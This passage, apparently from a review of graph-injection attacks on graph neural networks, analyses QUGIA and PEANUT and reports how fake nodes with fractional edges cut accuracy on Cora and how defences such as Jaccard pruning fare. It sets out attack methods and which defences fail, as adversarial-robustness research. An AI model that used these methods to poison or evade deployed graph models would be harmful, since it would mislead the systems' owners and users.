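QUGIA was clearly the strongest attack, but these results don't show how much of its advantage came from avoiding a surrogate. Liu and colleagues gave each gradient-based attack a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, so those attacks did not face the mismatch that QUGIA is meant to avoid. QUGIA's advantage could also come from its choice of links, from starting with the target's own features, or from the extra information it gets from queries.

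The attacker needs the victim's prediction scores for many versions of each fake node. If each node takes 100 trials, the 135 fake nodes on Cora require 13,500 queries, and every query must include a fake node whose features are not yet final. On a social network, this would mean repeatedly editing a fake profile and checking how the model classified other people.

Trial and error takes much longer for poisoning than for evasion, because the attacker can't see how a fake node affects training until the owner retrains the model. With monthly retraining, 100 trials would take more than eight years. A poisoning attacker could instead design the nodes against the current model and leave them in place for the next training run, as GraphTextack does. Liu and colleagues tested only evasion.

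### PEANUT: one query and fractional edges

*PEANUT* needs only one query, which returns the victim's scores for every node. It does not train a surrogate or optimise features, and in its basic form the fake nodes' features are all zeros.

Such a node still does damage by carrying information between real nodes that would otherwise be far apart. For a two-layer linearised GNN, let $S_v$ hold the normalised weights of the links between real and fake nodes, and let $\Theta$ be the victim's weights. The total change in the real nodes' scores is

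$$\lVert Z'-Z\rVert_F^2=\lVert S_vS_v^\top X\Theta\rVert_F^2,$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are the scores before and after the attack, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Multiplying by $S_v^\top$ carries the real nodes' information to the fake nodes, and multiplying by $S_v$ carries it back. If the sum of squared link weights may not exceed $\Delta^2$, the largest change comes from making the links proportional to the main eigenvector of $X\Theta(X\Theta)^\top$. The attacker can't see $\Theta$, so PEANUT uses the main eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$ instead.

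A large change in the scores doesn't always change a prediction, since the correct class may still have the highest score. The table shows how many percentage points a linearised GNN's accuracy on Cora falls from its clean-graph value of 86.9%.

| Attack | 1% fake nodes | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIA | 1.3 | 16.8 | 29.1 |
| ATDGIA | 2.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| Random fractional edges | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
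| PEANUT | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 |

Random fractional edges beat both optimised attacks at the two larger budgets. Choosing the edges by the eigenvector instead of at random accounts for more than half of PEANUT's lead over ATDGIA with 5% fake nodes, but only about a tenth of it with 10%. The rest probably comes from the form of the budget, which limits the sum of squared weights, so small weights use very little of it. With 135 fake nodes, the budget allows about 660 whole edges. Spreading it evenly over all 365,580 possible edges gives each a weight of 0.043, for a total weight more than 23 times as large. PEANUT's actual total is lower because it drops negative weights and doesn't spread the rest evenly, but the comparison still favours fractional edges.

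The damage depends heavily on the victim's architecture. With 5% fake nodes, PEANUT lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 39.0 points but that of GraphSAGE, a GNN that takes a plain average of each node's neighbours, by only 3.1. When GraphSAGE summed its neighbours' features instead, its accuracy fell by 49.3 points. GIN, another GNN, normally sums them, and switching it to averaging cut its drop in accuracy from about 50 points to 4.7. But giving the fake nodes random positive features lowered the accuracy of GraphSAGE by 54.5 points even with averaging, so testing only the basic attack would have made this model look safe.

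Jaccard pruning helps if the threshold is high enough. In these tests, the attacker copied the fake nodes' features from random real nodes, because all-zero features would be easy to spot. With 10% fake nodes, the linearised model lost 37.8 points of accuracy at a threshold of 0.01 but only 3.7 at 0.05. Low-rank filtering barely helped. One version lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points and still lost 54.9 points under the attack.

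The owner of a citation network can use a simpler defence and reject any edge weight other than 0 or 1. This would not work for a traffic network whose edge weights depend on the distance between sensors. On one such network, PEANUT raised a model's average prediction error from 3.24 to 4.48, and a simpler attack that set the fake links according to each sensor's number of connections raised it to 4.81.
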